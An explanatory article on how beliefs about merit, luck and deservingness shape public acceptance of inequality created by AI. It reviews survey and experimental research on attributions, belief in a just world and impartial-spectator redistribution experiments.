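# How beliefs about merit shape public acceptance of inequality caused by AI

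## What meritocratic belief is, and which inequalities AI creates

Meritocratic belief is the belief that effort and ability decide, or ought to decide, who gets ahead. The word "meritocracy" goes back to a 1958 satire by the British sociologist Michael Young, who imagined a society that handed out wealth, jobs and power according to intelligence and effort. Young meant it as a warning, but most people now use the word as praise. Social scientists study the belief because people accept large gaps in income and wealth more readily when they think those at the top earned their place.

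Artificial intelligence (AI) has made some founders and investors extremely rich very quickly, and it may put many other people out of work. A public that believes people earn their success may or may not accept fortunes and losses on that scale, depending on what people mean by merit and which inequality they have in mind.

### The terms

The term "meritocratic belief" covers two different beliefs. Descriptive meritocratic belief is the belief that effort and ability do decide who gets ahead. A father expresses this belief when he tells his daughter that the family in the big house simply worked harder than everyone else. Normative meritocratic belief, which many psychologists call "prescriptive", is the belief that effort and ability should decide who gets ahead. A shop assistant who thinks the best seller should become manager holds this belief, even if she expects the owner's nephew to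 get the job.

An attribution is the cause a person assigns to an outcome, such as effort, talent, luck, family background or the rules of the economy. When a woman buys an expensive car, one neighbour attributes it to overtime and another to an inheritance. Deservingness is the judgement that a person has a fair claim to what they have or receive. The neighbour who credits overtime will probably think she deserves the car. Inequality acceptance is how large a gap people leave in place, or say they would leave in place, when they could reduce it. Four friends who win a pub quiz and give half the prize to the one who answered most of the questions accept a gap, since they could have split the money evenly.

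Whether people attribute economic success to effort or luck tends to shape how deserved they think it is, which in turn shapes how much inequality they accept. In *Misperceiving economic success* (2025), a large survey experiment in the United States, economic rewards changed participants' beliefs about effort and luck, and those beliefs affected how much inequality they accepted.

Governments can address inequality through redistribution or predistribution. Redistribution uses taxes and transfers to move income or wealth after the market has distributed it, as when income tax pays for a laid-off worker's unemployment benefit. Predistribution changes what people earn or own in the first place, through policies such as wage rules, training or shared ownership. A minimum wage, for example, raises a cleaner's pay before tax. Labour income comes from working, while capital income comes from owning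 assets such as shares, software or data centres. A nurse's salary is labour income, and any dividends the nurse receives on shares are capital income.

### Why "is" and "ought" pull apart

People can believe that merit should determine success and still doubt that it does. In *The Merit of Meritocracy* (2011), Son Hing, Bobocel and colleagues gave students in Canada pairs of statements that differed only in the verb, such as that success "is" or "ought to be" possible for anyone who works hard enough. On a seven-point scale, the 158 students who answered both sets averaged 5.64 for "ought" and 4.66 for "is". The two beliefs were only weakly correlated (r = 0.27), and the researchers noted that some of that correlation could have come from answering near-identically worded statements in one sitting.

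Students who thought that merit does decide outcomes were also somewhat more conservative, warmer towards police and politicians, and more inclined to see some social groups as ranking above others. These links were weak, between 0.17 and 0.25, but the belief that merit ought to decide outcomes had no reliable link to any of those attitudes.

In their next study, 104 students judged a hiring decision at a radio station. A man got the job over a candidate who was better on three of the four criteria. Half the students read that the rejected candidate was a woman, and half that it was another man. When the rejected candidate was a woman, students who doubted that society rewards merit judged the decision less fair the more strongly they wanted merit to decide. Among students who thought that society already rewards merit, the strength of that wish made no significant difference, and they tended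 to see the decision as fairer.

The same principle can therefore lead people to object to an outcome or be unconcerned by it, depending on what they believe about the system. But when both candidates were men, how strongly students favored merit made no difference to their judgment, although the researchers had expected those who favored it to object there too. This suggests that people object to a breach of merit when it looks like bias, but perhaps not when it looks like one odd decision. The study had about fifty students in each group and asked about hiring, so it offers only a hint of how people might judge fortunes made from AI.

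Normative belief also has more than one part. A project described by the Dutch research programme SCOOP found that people with a stronger descriptive belief saw both educational and ethnic inequalities as fairer. People who supported equal opportunity tended to see both as less fair. Those who supported the principle that people should get what they deserve tended to accept gaps between the more and the less educated, but not ethnic gaps.

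People also disagree about what counts as merit. Kwon and Erola (2026), in *Access to Higher Education and Support for Meritocracy*, separated effort, skill and education in survey data from more than 30 countries. College-educated respondents were less inclined than others to want effort rewarded, and more inclined to want skill and education rewarded. The data are from 2009, before today's AI tools, but the distinction also applies to work done with AI. A worker who uses a well-chosen prompt to finish a day's work in an hour has shown skill but perhaps not much effort, so two people who both want merit rewarded can disagree about whether she earned her pay.

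AI can open at least three gaps, which people may attribute to different causes. The first is in labour income, between workers who use AI well and other workers. The second is mostly in capital, between the owners of AI firms and everyone else. The third is between workers displaced by AI and those who keep their jobs, and it may not result from anything either group did.

### Workers who use AI well and other workers

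In the United States, better-educated workers are more likely to use AI. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) reported that 43 per cent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10 per cent of workers with a high school education or less. Workers who used AI were also more likely to say it would improve their careers than replace their jobs.

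Experiments point the other way, at least within a single job. The economist Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, goes through four of the best known:

- Among more than 5,000 customer-support agents, the less experienced resolved 30 per cent more issues per hour with AI. The most experienced got slightly faster, and the quality of their work slipped a little.
- College-educated professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks produced better work, and those with the lowest initial scores gained most.
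- Among consultants at Boston Consulting Group, quality rose by about 43 per cent for the weaker performers and 17 per cent for the stronger half.
- On a business problem-solving task, AI closed about 75 per cent of the productivity gap between adults with a high school education and adults with more.

These measurements agree with one another, but they measure output rather than pay, and everyone in each study did the same task. Lichtinger objects that people in the wider economy do different tasks. If AI makes lawyers and programmers much more productive and does little for waiters and carers, the gap between occupations can widen while the gap within each one narrows. *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, from the research centre GovAI, contains an earlier version of this warning and supports it by citing some estimates that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the growth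 in US wage inequality over the past four decades.

AI may also narrow wage gaps by lowering the expertise that well-paid occupations require, which lets more people compete for the work. In an economic model by Lichtinger and a co-author, predicted productivity gains widen wage gaps, while easier entry narrows them. Which effect is larger depends on the occupation. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet measured AI's effect on the overall spread of wages.

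### Owners of AI firms and everyone else

The fortunes of some owners of AI companies have recently grown by billions of dollars. *Umetna inteligenca ustvarja milijarderje* (2026), an August article in the Slovene technology magazine Monitor, reports a brokerage site's analysis of Forbes data. Investors valued Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, at $965 billion, more than its rival OpenAI. Over twelve months, the fortune of each of Anthropic's seven founders rose from $1.2 billion to $15.5 billion. The fortune of Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, rose from just under $1 billion to $39.5 billion.

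*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the number of AI billionaires worldwide at 86. The Swiss bank UBS used a broader category, "moonshot billionaires", meaning those who put a lot of money into risky new technologies. It counted 440 of them, with a combined wealth of $5.6 trillion. AI makes up nearly 40 per cent of that, or a little over $2 trillion, according to *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026). Since 2020 this group's wealth has grown by 19.3 per cent a year, more than twice the rate for billionaires in general.

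Most of this wealth is on paper. A valuation is what investors think a company is worth at a given moment, and it can fall. A founder whose stake has risen by $14 billion has not received $14 billion in income, which is one reason wealth and income statistics can move in different directions.

They have done so in the United States. Between 2022 and 2025, the median wealth of the richest tenth of families rose by 31 per cent to $3.6 million, while broad gains in income slightly reduced income inequality, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of family finances (Rugaber 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*). The top 1 per cent hold 32.5 per cent of household wealth, the highest share in records that go back to 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3 per cent (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

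Estimates for the richest tenth as a whole vary more. In July Barr put its share of wealth at 59 per cent, and in November, using a different Federal Reserve source, at nearly three-quarters. In both sources, the bottom half holds less than 3 per cent.

AI affects the wealth gap mainly through the stock market. CBS News attributed much of the market's strong gains in 2025 to investment in AI, and added that wealthier households benefit most because they keep more of their wealth in shares. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), a report on Barr's November speech, shows that ownership is narrow, with households between the middle and the top tenth of the wealth distribution holding only 17 per cent of publicly traded stocks by value. AI has therefore probably widened the wealth gap, though neither source estimates by how much.

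The same caution applies to labour's share of income, measured here as workers' pay and benefits as a share of the output of businesses outside farming (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). It fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series begins in 1947, and the share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares the latest drop with a 9 per cent rise in corporate profits in the same quarter.

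Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of income across the whole economy in the third quarter, on a separate Commerce Department measure reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Labour's share of income began to fall in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. In November Barr listed three explanations from the research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by a few companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. He also said that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital account for part, but not all, of the fall. The economist Paul Krugman argues that ownership of assets has been the main factor in American inequality since about 2000. AI may be speeding up the decline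 in labour's share, which has been especially steep over the past year, but the published figures don't show how much of it is due to AI.

In July Barr described a scenario in which a few firms dominate AI, because data and computing power favour the largest firms and because AI helps to build better AI. The returns would then go mainly to owners. He said that he was not predicting this. In the opposite scenario, competition makes AI cheap and available to everyone, including small businesses.

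### Displaced workers and those kept on

Forecasts and measurements of AI's effects differ most for jobs. In a February speech, Barr described three possible paths for the labour market, including a "jobless boom" in which output grows while large parts of the workforce become "essentially unemployable", according to HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026). By July he still found little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy. He noted that new technologies have long created more jobs than they destroyed, but that some workers suffered large and lasting harm.

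The clearest effect so far is on people at the start of their careers. Barr cited some evidence that AI has made it harder for young workers to enter certain occupations. Lichtinger and a co-author found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) relative to firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. They attribute the difference to the tasks each group does. First-year lawyers draft memos and junior analysts clean data, both of which current AI does well, while partners and senior analysts spend more of their time on clients and strategy.

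The experiments on customer-support agents and consultants measured how much an AI tool helped workers, so they could not measure whether employers would decide to do without those workers. Junior staff can gain the most from AI in a trial and still be the people firms stop hiring.

Much of the loss may therefore take the form of jobs that never appear, which makes it harder for people to attribute the loss to AI. A worker whose employer replaces her with software knows why she lost her job, but a graduate who cannot find work because firms have stopped advertising junior posts may blame the economy, the employers or herself.

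## Why people assume that outcomes are deserved

A graduate who cannot find a first job may blame herself, and her neighbours may agree. They pick a cause for her trouble, decide whether she could have done anything about it, and feel either sorry for her or annoyed with her, and from this they judge what she deserves. People can also reason in the opposite direction, starting from the outcome, assuming that it must be fair, and then looking for something in the person that would make it so. Psychologists use the term "belief in a just world" for the tendency to assume that people generally get what they deserve.

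### Working backwards from the outcome

The American psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people need to believe that outcomes are deserved. Someone who thought effort and reward were unrelated would have little reason to plan, save or study. An innocent person's suffering threatens this belief, and observers can protect it by thinking less of the victim's character.

Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, tested this on 72 women taking an introductory psychology course, who thought the study was about how people show emotion. The women met another student, who was secretly working with the researchers, then watched her on a monitor for ten minutes as she tried to learn pairs of nonsense syllables. She cried out as she seemed to receive painful electric shocks for her mistakes, but the shocks were fake and the footage was a recording. The researchers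 chose a task on which anyone would make mistakes, so that observers would have little reason to blame her.

The observers then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. The researchers subtracted the rating that each observer had given herself beforehand, so a score below zero means that she thought less of the victim than of herself. In earlier work with the same scales, students had tended to rate other people slightly above themselves. Here the average depended on what the observers believed would happen next:

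- Observers who had voted to move the victim to a paid version of the task, and knew that the vote had succeeded, gave her −5.07.
- Observers who thought the experiment was over gave her −12.85.
- Observers who had voted to help her but did not yet know the result gave her −25.18.
- Observers who expected to watch another ten minutes of shocks, and could do nothing about it, gave her −25.78.
- Observers who had heard her agree to the shocks, reluctantly, so that they could get their course credit gave her −34.00.

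Another group met the victim and saw that she was fine before watching a recording of a past session. They rated her about the same as observers who thought the experiment was over. Even observers who wanted to help her thought less of her unless they knew that she would be all right. The woman who suffered for the observers' sake received the lowest rating, which fits Lerner's theory, since her suffering was the hardest to reconcile with a just world.

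The groups had only 9 to 14 members each, and some of the differences are uncertain. Later accounts usually contrast observers who expected the woman's suffering to continue with observers who thought it had ended, but the gap between those two groups on the main scale was not statistically reliable. The gap between observers who could do nothing and observers who had secured her a reward was reliable. The lower rating for the woman who volunteered was reliable on the 15 scales but not on a second measure of how attractive she seemed.

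The students also wrote comments on the experiment before they learned the truth about it. In these comments, 65 students gave a clearly favourable or unfavourable opinion, and 40 of these opinions were favourable. Students who liked the experiment rated the victim at −24.35 on average, compared with −5.16 among those who condemned it. Most students seem to have found fault with the experiment or the victim, rather than both. They formed both opinions themselves, so the comparison cannot show that one caused the other. Similarly, someone who watches a neighbour go bankrupt can conclude that the rules are bad or that the neighbour was careless. Lerner and Simmons could not explain why some people blame the situation and others blame the victim.

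People can reason the same way about good fortune. In an earlier experiment by Lerner, observers persuaded themselves that a worker who received a reward by chance had done better work than a partner who received nothing, but they did not find him more likable. Lerner and Simmons took this to mean that people prefer to explain an outcome by what someone did, and turn to the person's character when they cannot point to an action, though they admitted that this was mostly conjecture.

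Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the harsh view of victims. In *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020) gathered 55 experiments that varied how unjust a victim's fate was. Eight showed the victim in pain over closed-circuit television, much as the original did. In all eight, observers thought less of the victim when the injustice was greater, by 0.53 to 1.69 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). But those experiments were small, with 20 to 86 participants. In experiments that used written descriptions, the effect of greater injustice ranged from lowering people's opinion of the victim by 1.41 standard deviations to raising it by 0.81.

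Dawtry and colleagues found that more emotionally powerful experiments produced larger effects. Most of those experiments were also older, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the period. The researchers therefore ran two new experiments, and in both, a more vivid presentation led people to think less of an innocent victim.

The wording of the ratings matters too. People know they are not supposed to speak ill of an innocent victim, and Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2017) argued in *Derogating innocent victims* that rating the victim relative to someone else lets them do it less openly. Lerner and Simmons's score was relative, because it subtracted observers' ratings of themselves from their ratings of the victim. People mostly learn about layoffs and fortunes from news reports, which are more like written descriptions of a victim than a live feed of one. The classic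 experiment therefore probably overstates how readily the public thinks badly of the character of people who lose out.

### Choosing a cause and judging control

People probably begin most judgements about money by identifying a cause. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985), the psychologist Bernard Weiner set out how people use causes. He writes in a later review (Weiner, 2018) that people look for a cause mainly when something bad and unexpected happens. They also tend to choose from a short list. For success and failure, the causes are usually ability and effort. For poverty, they include a lack of jobs, a lack of education, laziness and illness.

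Weiner sorts causes by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it). The table applies these dimensions to a student who fails an exam.

| Cause | Locus | Stability | Could the student control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low aptitude | Inside | Lasting | No |
| Too little effort | Inside | Usually temporary | Yes |
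| A hard exam | Outside | Lasting | No |
| Bad luck | Outside | Temporary | No |

Locus affects pride. A student is prouder of an A that she credits to her own work than of one the teacher gave to everyone. Stability affects expectations, because people who put a failure down to a lasting cause expect another one. Controllability matters most for deservingness. People get angry with a bright student who fails because she never studied, but they feel sorry for a student who fails because she lacks aptitude.

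*An attributional analysis of achievement motivation* (Weiner and Kukla, 1970) found that people judged results more favourably when the person had tried harder, and less favourably when the person had more ability. The most admired person is therefore someone who succeeds through hard work despite having little natural ability. On this theory, someone who attributes a billionaire's fortune to long hours has more reason to admire the billionaire than someone who attributes it to a gift for mathematics, even though effort and ability are both internal causes.

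Asking whether people blame "the individual" or "society" for poverty can mislead, because their reactions also depend on whether they think the person could have controlled the cause. Illness and laziness are both causes within the individual, but people tend to pity the sick and resent the lazy. In Weiner's example, people judge obesity more harshly when they think overeating caused it than when they think genes did. People also consider whether someone else had control. A student with an unfair teacher could not have avoided a bad grade, but the teacher could have, so people blame the teacher. By the same reasoning, people may sympathize with a worker replaced by software and blame her employer, unless they think she could have foreseen it and retrained.

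Weiner's theory also predicts that anger makes people less willing to help and pity makes them more willing. Reisenzein (2014) notes that by 2004 researchers had tested this sequence, from perceived causes to emotions to helping, in 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants and had mostly found support for it. Weiner calls the links between causes and emotions "definitively replicable". As the theory's main author he is not a neutral judge, but the large number of studies supports his claim.

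The order of the steps is less certain. Most of the studies used causal modelling, which checks whether people's answers are consistent with a path from belief to feeling to willingness to help. The answers could also fit if some people felt angry first and then found a reason to blame, which is closer to Lerner's view. Weiner's theory also does not predict which cause a person will choose. One person may blame a shopkeeper's bankruptcy on laziness and another on a recession, and in the theory their feelings and willingness to help depend on that choice.

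### How Americans explain wealth and poverty

*Beliefs About Inequality*, a 1986 book by James Kluegel and Eliot Smith, is the standard work on how Americans explain wealth and poverty. In the 1980 national survey it draws on, Americans tended to attribute poverty to a lack of effort or thrift, and wealth to drive and hard work. Kluegel and Smith described the reasoning behind these answers, which they called the dominant ideology. It holds that opportunity is open to everyone, that people's own efforts and talents therefore decide where they end up, and that the gaps between them are therefore fair. The first two steps make up a descriptive belief in meritocracy, and the last also requires a normative one.

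Many of the same Americans also agreed with causes outside the person, such as low wages, poor schools and inherited money. Kluegel and Smith concluded that people add these explanations to the individual ones without giving those up. Someone can say that the poor never had a chance and, minutes later, that anyone who works hard can make it. A survey that asks about only one kind of cause will therefore miss part of what its respondents believe. The data are more than 45 years old and cover only the United States, so the balance between the two kinds of explanation may be different now or in other countries.

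### Whether the poor defend the system too

The dominant ideology suits people at the top, so it is unsurprising when they believe it. System justification theory, which the psychologist John Jost developed with several colleagues, holds that people want to see the existing social order as fair and legitimate, whether or not it serves them. In its strongest form, the theory predicts that those who lose most will sometimes defend the order most, because they find it painful to be at the bottom of a system they think is unjust. In 2003 Jost and colleagues reported support from American national surveys, in which people on low incomes were more likely than people on high incomes to say that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard.

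In 2013 the psychologist Mark Brandt looked for the same pattern in much larger surveys from the United States and dozens of other countries, and found no consistent evidence that people of lower status saw their society as more legitimate.

In *The relevance of meritocratic beliefs for redistributive preferences increases with income*, Pañeda-Fernández, Kamphorst and colleagues (2026) examined whether belief in merit explains why poor people accept inequality. They used a cross-national survey and an experimental game in which they varied the players' income and how fairly merit seemed to determine it. Richer people who saw rewards as earned wanted less redistribution than other rich people did. Poorer people wanted more redistribution regardless of how meritocratic they thought their society was. The researchers concluded that belief in merit helps to explain why the rich do not ask for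 more redistribution, but not why the poor accept as much inequality as they do.

The two findings are compatible with a weaker version of Jost's claim. Poor people may well agree that pay gaps are useful, or that hard work is rewarded, and still want higher taxes on the rich. The newer evidence counts against the idea that agreeing with such statements makes them content with their share.

### Belief in a just world and the size of the gap

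Belief in a just world could make inequality seem fairer, or it could make it seem smaller. Two social psychologists at the University of Mannheim tested both possibilities in *Seeing is believing* (2025) and contrasted their prediction with system justification theory. Someone who wants to defend the system can admit that the gap is huge and call it legitimate, whereas someone who needs the world to be fair has a motive not to notice how big it is.

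In the first of their three studies, the researchers told 600 Germans about an invented "fairness index" of countries. Some participants read that Germany was a fair country where effort and hard work decided success. Others read that it was an unfair country where success depended on outside circumstances. All of them then wrote down an example. The researchers measured how large people thought inequality was by asking which of six bar charts showed the distribution of income in Germany. They measured how people evaluated inequality by asking how much they agreed with statements such as "Real opportunities to succeed in life are only available to the wealthy".

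The manipulation raised belief in a just world by 0.29 standard deviations. Participants who had read that Germany was fair picked charts showing less inequality, by 0.20 standard deviations, and judged inequality less harshly, by 0.33. These figures exclude 57 people who misunderstood the task or wrote the wrong kind of example, and the researchers had not planned most of these exclusions in advance. With all 600 participants included, the effect on how much inequality people perceived fell to 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. The effect on how harshly they judged it fell to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

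The surviving effect also has problems. The paper's group averages for the evaluation run in the opposite direction to its text and chart, probably because somebody swapped two numbers. More importantly, the researchers had just told half the participants that outside circumstances decide success in Germany, and then asked them whether only the wealthy have real opportunities. Some may have repeated what they had read. That would show that claims about fairness affect how people view inequality, but it would be weak evidence of a deep need to see the world as just.

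The other two studies surveyed 839 and 743 people, in samples that matched the German population on age, income, education and other traits. Those who believed more strongly in a just world saw less inequality and judged it less harshly. The results were nearly the same in both samples, with standardised coefficients between −0.11 and −0.13, so the belief accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the differences between people in these views. Whether people thought inequality was unfair fully explained the link with harsh judgement, but not the link with perceived size. The researchers suggest that people who find the bar charts hard to judge may guess from their general sense of whether the world is fair.

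The third study used answers from 36,281 people in 40 countries, collected in 2009. That survey had no just-world questions, so the researchers instead used answers about what it takes to get ahead, such as hard work, rich parents or bribes, which are closer to a measure of descriptive meritocratic belief. The associations were in the same direction but weaker, and they varied a good deal between countries. Together, the three studies provide fair evidence of a small and fairly general association, but only weak evidence that belief in a just world causes people to see a smaller gap.

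### What winning does to belief in merit

People's own success may influence their beliefs about merit more strongly. In *Misperceiving economic success*, the economists Dietmar Fehr and Martin Vollmann gave 1,825 American online workers three minutes to retype random strings of letters. A computer assigned each worker either 5-letter or 15-letter strings. The workers knew that there were two versions but not which one they had. The experimenters then paired workers who had different versions and paid $2 to whoever had typed more strings and nothing to the other. Workers with short strings typed 35 on average and workers with long strings typed 10, so nearly all the winners won because of the version they were assigned.

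Workers with the short strings gave effort 70 per cent of the credit for success in the task, and workers with the long strings gave it 54 per cent. Because chance decided who got which version, the 16-point difference is good evidence that winning itself leads people to give effort more credit. Conservatives credited effort about 4 points more than liberals did, but winning raised the credit by the same amount in both groups.

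Each worker could then divide the $2. On average, those with short strings, nearly all of them winners, left a gap equivalent to a split of $1.79 for the winner and 21 cents for the loser. Those with long strings left a gap equivalent to about $1.40 and 60 cents. Fehr and Vollmann use these choices to show that such beliefs affect how much inequality people accept, but the case for this finding is weaker. Their method assumes that winning changed the split only by changing beliefs, but the workers were dividing their own money, and a winner who shares less is better off whatever she believes. Fehr and Vollmann point out that neither side was simply greedy, and that losers could have had an even split but usually settled for less.

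The workers could also find out which version they'd had and how their opponent had scored, but about half would not give up even one cent for the information. The share was 52 per cent among those with short strings and 46 per cent among those with long ones, and those with short strings valued the information at about a cent less on average. Fehr and Vollmann interpret this as successful people preferring not to know. The difference is small, though, and many of the losers did not want to know either. Some people may have avoided an unwelcome truth, and others may not have cared how hard a three-minute typing task was.

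Blouin, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The meritocratic illusion*, dealt with self-interest by having people set taxes that they would never pay. More than 400 participants at a British university did timed sums and also entered a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of winning. A computer picked either the sums or the lottery to decide whether each person got £15 or £5. Participants then proposed one tax on other people's high earnings from the sums and another on high earnings from the lottery. Lottery winners set the tax on earnings from the sums 21 percentage points lower than lottery losers did.

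A similar experiment with Americans online found a gap of 14 points. It also asked observers who had not taken part, and they set about the same tax as the losers. In this experiment, winning moved people away from a neutral view, while losing had no clear effect. The comparison of losers and observers included only 152 people, so it could have missed a modest effect of losing.

In Britain, some participants learned only how much they had earned, while others also learned whether it came from the lottery or the sums. In earlier experiments, where people knew the source of their money, lottery winners had set lower taxes on lottery income but not on income from effort. Blouin and colleagues argue that lottery winners in the British study behaved differently because many could tell themselves they had earned the money. Learning the source raised the tax that lottery winners set on income from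 effort by about 12 points relative to its effect on people who had won through the sums. On the published estimates, lottery winners raised their tax by between 5 and 6 points, and people who had won through the sums lowered theirs by roughly 7, though the decrease could be due to chance. Learning the truth did seem to weaken lottery winners' belief that they had earned the money, but the evidence comes from 162 high earners and is weaker than the 12-point figure suggests.

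Participants then did a logic puzzle that could earn them £2. They had to choose which cards to turn over to check a statement such as "if a participant becomes rich, they must have worked hard". The right answer is the card for a rich person and the card for someone who did not work hard, since only those two can prove the statement wrong. High earners who did not know where their money came from did worse at testing the statement about hard work than the matching one about luck. Among those who knew, the difference largely disappeared. Blouin and colleagues conclude that people give up money to protect a flattering belief. But their paper is inconsistent about which statement is which, so the result needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

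## What experiments show about luck, effort and fair pay

People who win tend to credit their own effort, and people who divide their own money tend to keep more of it, so neither group's choices reliably show what it thinks is fair. An impartial spectator experiment avoids both problems by having a person with no stake divide real money between two others. The researchers tell this person whether luck or effort caused the gap between the two, so the choice mostly reflects the person's beliefs about what people ought to get.

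### From the workers' task to the final split

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, used the method to compare Americans with Norwegians. They hired 1,334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker received $2 for taking part and did short tasks, such as unscrambling sentences or recognising codes, without knowing what the tasks would pay. They then paired workers who had done the same task and assigned $6 to one and nothing to the other. They told the workers how the $6 would be assigned and that a third person could change the split, but didn't tell them who had won.

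The third person, the spectator, was one of about 1,000 adults in each country whom survey firms had recruited to resemble the population. Each spectator made one decision about one pair of workers. She could leave the split at $6 and $0 or move any whole number of dollars to the worker who had $0. She did not know the workers' nationality. The workers received the money a few days later.

Chance decided which of three versions a spectator saw:

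- In the luck version, a lottery had picked the worker who got the $6.
- In the merit version, the $6 had gone to the worker who did better on the task.
- In the cost version, a lottery had picked the winner, and every dollar given to the loser took two dollars from the winner. An even split therefore left each worker with $2 and destroyed the other $2.

The researchers then measured implemented inequality, which is the gap between the two payments divided by their total:

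implemented inequality = (larger payment − smaller payment) ÷ (larger payment + smaller payment)

If the spectator leaves the split at $6 and $0, implemented inequality is the $6 gap divided by the $6 total, or 1. If she changes it to $4 and $2, it is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. If she gives each worker $3, it is 0. Almås and colleagues treat this number as the two-person equivalent of the Gini coefficient, which statisticians use to measure inequality in whole countries.

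The luck and merit versions differ only in the source of the gap, so any difference between their average splits shows how much the source matters to people.

### Americans, Norwegians and three views of fairness

Replacing luck with merit as the source of inequality raised implemented inequality by 0.20 among Americans and 0.15 among Norwegians, a difference that could be due to chance. When a lottery had picked the winner, 54 per cent of Americans split the money evenly, compared with 15 per cent when the winner had done better work. In Norway the share fell from 78 to 36 per cent.

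When redistribution destroyed some of the money, implemented inequality rose by only 0.01 in the United States and 0.05 in Norway, even though economists often treat lost output as the main argument against redistribution. Neither increase was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Americans left larger gaps than Norwegians in all three versions. Across the versions, the inequality they left averaged 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. Politics mattered less than nationality. Americans who were not conservative left more inequality, at 0.40 on average, than Norwegian conservatives, at 0.32. American conservatives averaged 0.51.

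To explain the difference, Almås and colleagues estimated how many people hold each of three views. An egalitarian thinks both workers should get the same, whatever caused the gap. A meritocrat thinks a worker should get more for performing better but not for winning a lottery. A libertarian, in this research, thinks the starting split is fair whether it came from performance or luck.

| View of fairness | United States | Norway |
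|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| None of the three | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers could not label individuals and instead inferred the share of each type by comparing groups. They counted the share who split evenly in the merit version as egalitarian, and the share who left everything with the winner in the luck version as libertarian. To estimate the share of meritocrats, they subtracted the share who favoured the winner in the luck version from the share who did so in the merit version. The libertarian label is the loosest of the three because it covers both people who think a lottery prize rightfully belongs to the winner and people who would rather not interfere.

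Americans in this experiment were no more meritocratic than Norwegians, although Americans' greater tolerance of inequality is usually explained by a stronger belief in merit. The gap arose because more Americans accepted inequality caused by luck, while more Norwegians wanted equal pay even for unequal work. Outside the experiment, where nobody tells people why one person is richer than another, the two countries may also differ in their beliefs about what causes inequality, which could widen the gap.

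The distinction between luck and merit matters much less in some other countries. *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) reviews a later study by Almås and others that gave similar choices to 65,000 people in 60 countries. The increase in inequality that people chose when it came from merit rather than luck ranged from about 0.6 in Canada to nearly zero in India. The average inequality they chose ranged from about 0.3 in Canada and Brazil to about 0.7 in China.

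### Luck that works through performance

A lottery is an unusually obvious kind of luck. In a 2023 survey reported in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2024), American households named unequal opportunities as the most important influence on economic success. Opportunities are harder to judge than lotteries because they work together with effort. Preuss and colleagues give the example of Bill Gates, who attended one of the few high schools with unlimited access to a computer terminal and also said he did not believe in weekends or vacations. Nobody can say how much of Microsoft's success came from his early access to a computer and how much came from his hard work.

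The researchers recreated this problem on a small scale by having pairs of workers compete for a single prize, with 1,170 Americans as spectators. Some spectators saw "lucky outcomes", where a coin flip might decide the winner, and they knew how likely that was. Others saw "lucky opportunities", where the researchers multiplied each worker's completed tasks by a randomly assigned number and gave the prize to the worker with the higher result. A worker with a multiplier of 1.2 who finished 18 tasks would beat a worker with a multiplier of 1 who finished 20. These spectators saw the multipliers but not the number of tasks.

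Spectators moved 27.6 per cent of the money to the loser when luck affected outcomes and 23.3 per cent when it affected opportunities. The difference appeared only when the better worker might have lost. As the chance of that rose, spectators moved more money in both cases, but the increase was about half as large when luck affected opportunities.

Part of the reason is that most workers finish similar numbers of tasks, so even a small multiplier changes the result of many contests, and each further increase changes fewer additional results. Spectators responded roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage, so they underrated the effect of small advantages. When the researchers told them how likely it was that the better worker had won, the difference in how they treated the two kinds of luck shrank significantly.

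People who want pay to depend on merit can mistakenly accept a good deal of inequality caused by luck. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, make a related argument that errors in how people update their beliefs may do as much to explain why they accept inequality as differences in their views of fairness.

Circumstances also affect how hard people try, and here better information helps less. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) reports experiments with about 9,000 Americans in which one worker earned 50 cents per task and the other 10 cents, by chance. In one version, the workers chose how much to do before they knew their rate, so they faced the same incentives. In the other version, they knew their rate from the start, and those on the high rate did about three times as many tasks as those on the low rate. Spectators could then divide the workers'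 pay however they liked.

Spectators gave the low-paid worker no more in the second version, where her pay rate had discouraged her, which suggests they did not care why she had done less. The sample was large enough for Andre to rule out even an extra 0.8 per cent of the total payment.

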